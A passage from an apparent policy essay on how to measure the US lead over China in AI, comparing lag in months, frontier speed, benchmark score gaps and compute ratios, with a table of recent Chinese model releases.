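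A government may have several aims for its export controls, and it may not want to publish all of them. It should use a separate measure for each aim, because an average of the measures would be hard to interpret.

The second remedy is to commit to the tests in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The commitment should also cover the weight given to each test, the dates, which models count, and how close two scores must be to count as equal, since each can change the measured lag by months. The government could still state its predictions for the November rule before the rule's effects appear in new models. Tests become too easy, so the plan should also provide for replacing them and for scoring the same models on the old and new versions.

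The third is to report the lag, the speed of the frontier and the score gap together. Any two of them roughly determine the third, so a reader can check whether the figures fit. Here is what such a report might look like for three Chinese releases, using Epoch AI's September scores:

| Chinese release | Lag | US speed during the lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 7.5 to 8.0 months | 10 points a year | 6.6 points |
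| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 5.2 to 6.0 months | 18 points a year | 8.2 points |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 13 points a year | 5.2 points |

A reader who saw only the first column would conclude that China was catching up throughout, while one who saw only the last would conclude that it fell behind and then caught up. The speed column reconciles the first two rows. The table leaves out the compute ratio, which belongs beside it in any discussion of export controls.

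None of these remedies removes the uncertainty. SPAR warns that controls could have unintended consequences if they depend on one specific estimate of the gap. A policy that makes sense whether the lag is four months or eight is safer than one that makes sense only if it is four.

### Does having many measures make it easier to cheat?

Having several measures to choose from makes it easier to find a trend that supports a given argument. Suppose the US lead were constant, and five measures of it each had an even chance of rising or falling. If they moved independently, there would be a 94% probability that at least one showed the lead growing and at least one showed it shrinking. Real measures tend to move together, so the real probability is lower, but anyone who looks through enough charts will probably find one that supports their argument.

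It is better to make people justify their choice of measure than to agree on a single official one. Developers would train their models for an official measure, and it would still be wrong for some purposes. If an analyst says that the danger is a downloadable hacking tool, a chart of chatbot votes is no use, even if its trend suits the argument. The analyst should also keep to the same measure when the next model comes out, and say what the obvious alternatives show.

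People can also reach a convenient conclusion without picking a convenient measure. In 2026, Sacks, Anthropic and Graylin all cited a narrow gap to support different policies. They could have agreed on the size of the gap to the month and still disagreed about what to do.

### Months as the default

If a report has room for only one figure, the lag in months is usually the best choice. Rescaling a test's scores doesn't change the lag, and readers know how long a month is. Unlike a score gap of 8 points, the lag can also be compared with the time needed to fix software, train staff and pass laws, so it suits the arguments about buying time and preparing for dangerous capabilities.

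The main objection to measuring the lead in months is that a month brings more progress when the frontier moves faster. If AI speeds up AI research, a six-month lead in 2028 could represent as much progress as a lead of a year or more does now. A steady lag in months would then badly mislead someone worried about a contest between the two countries' best models.

The backward-looking lag is also slow to register American advances, and no lag shows how many copies of a model each country can run.

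The lag in months is therefore a reasonable default for warning people how soon a capability may spread, provided the report specifies the capability and whether the lag looks backward or forward. Assessing a contest between the US and China also requires the speed of the frontier and the score gap. The compute ratio is the better starting point for measuring the direct effect of export controls, because it should change first.
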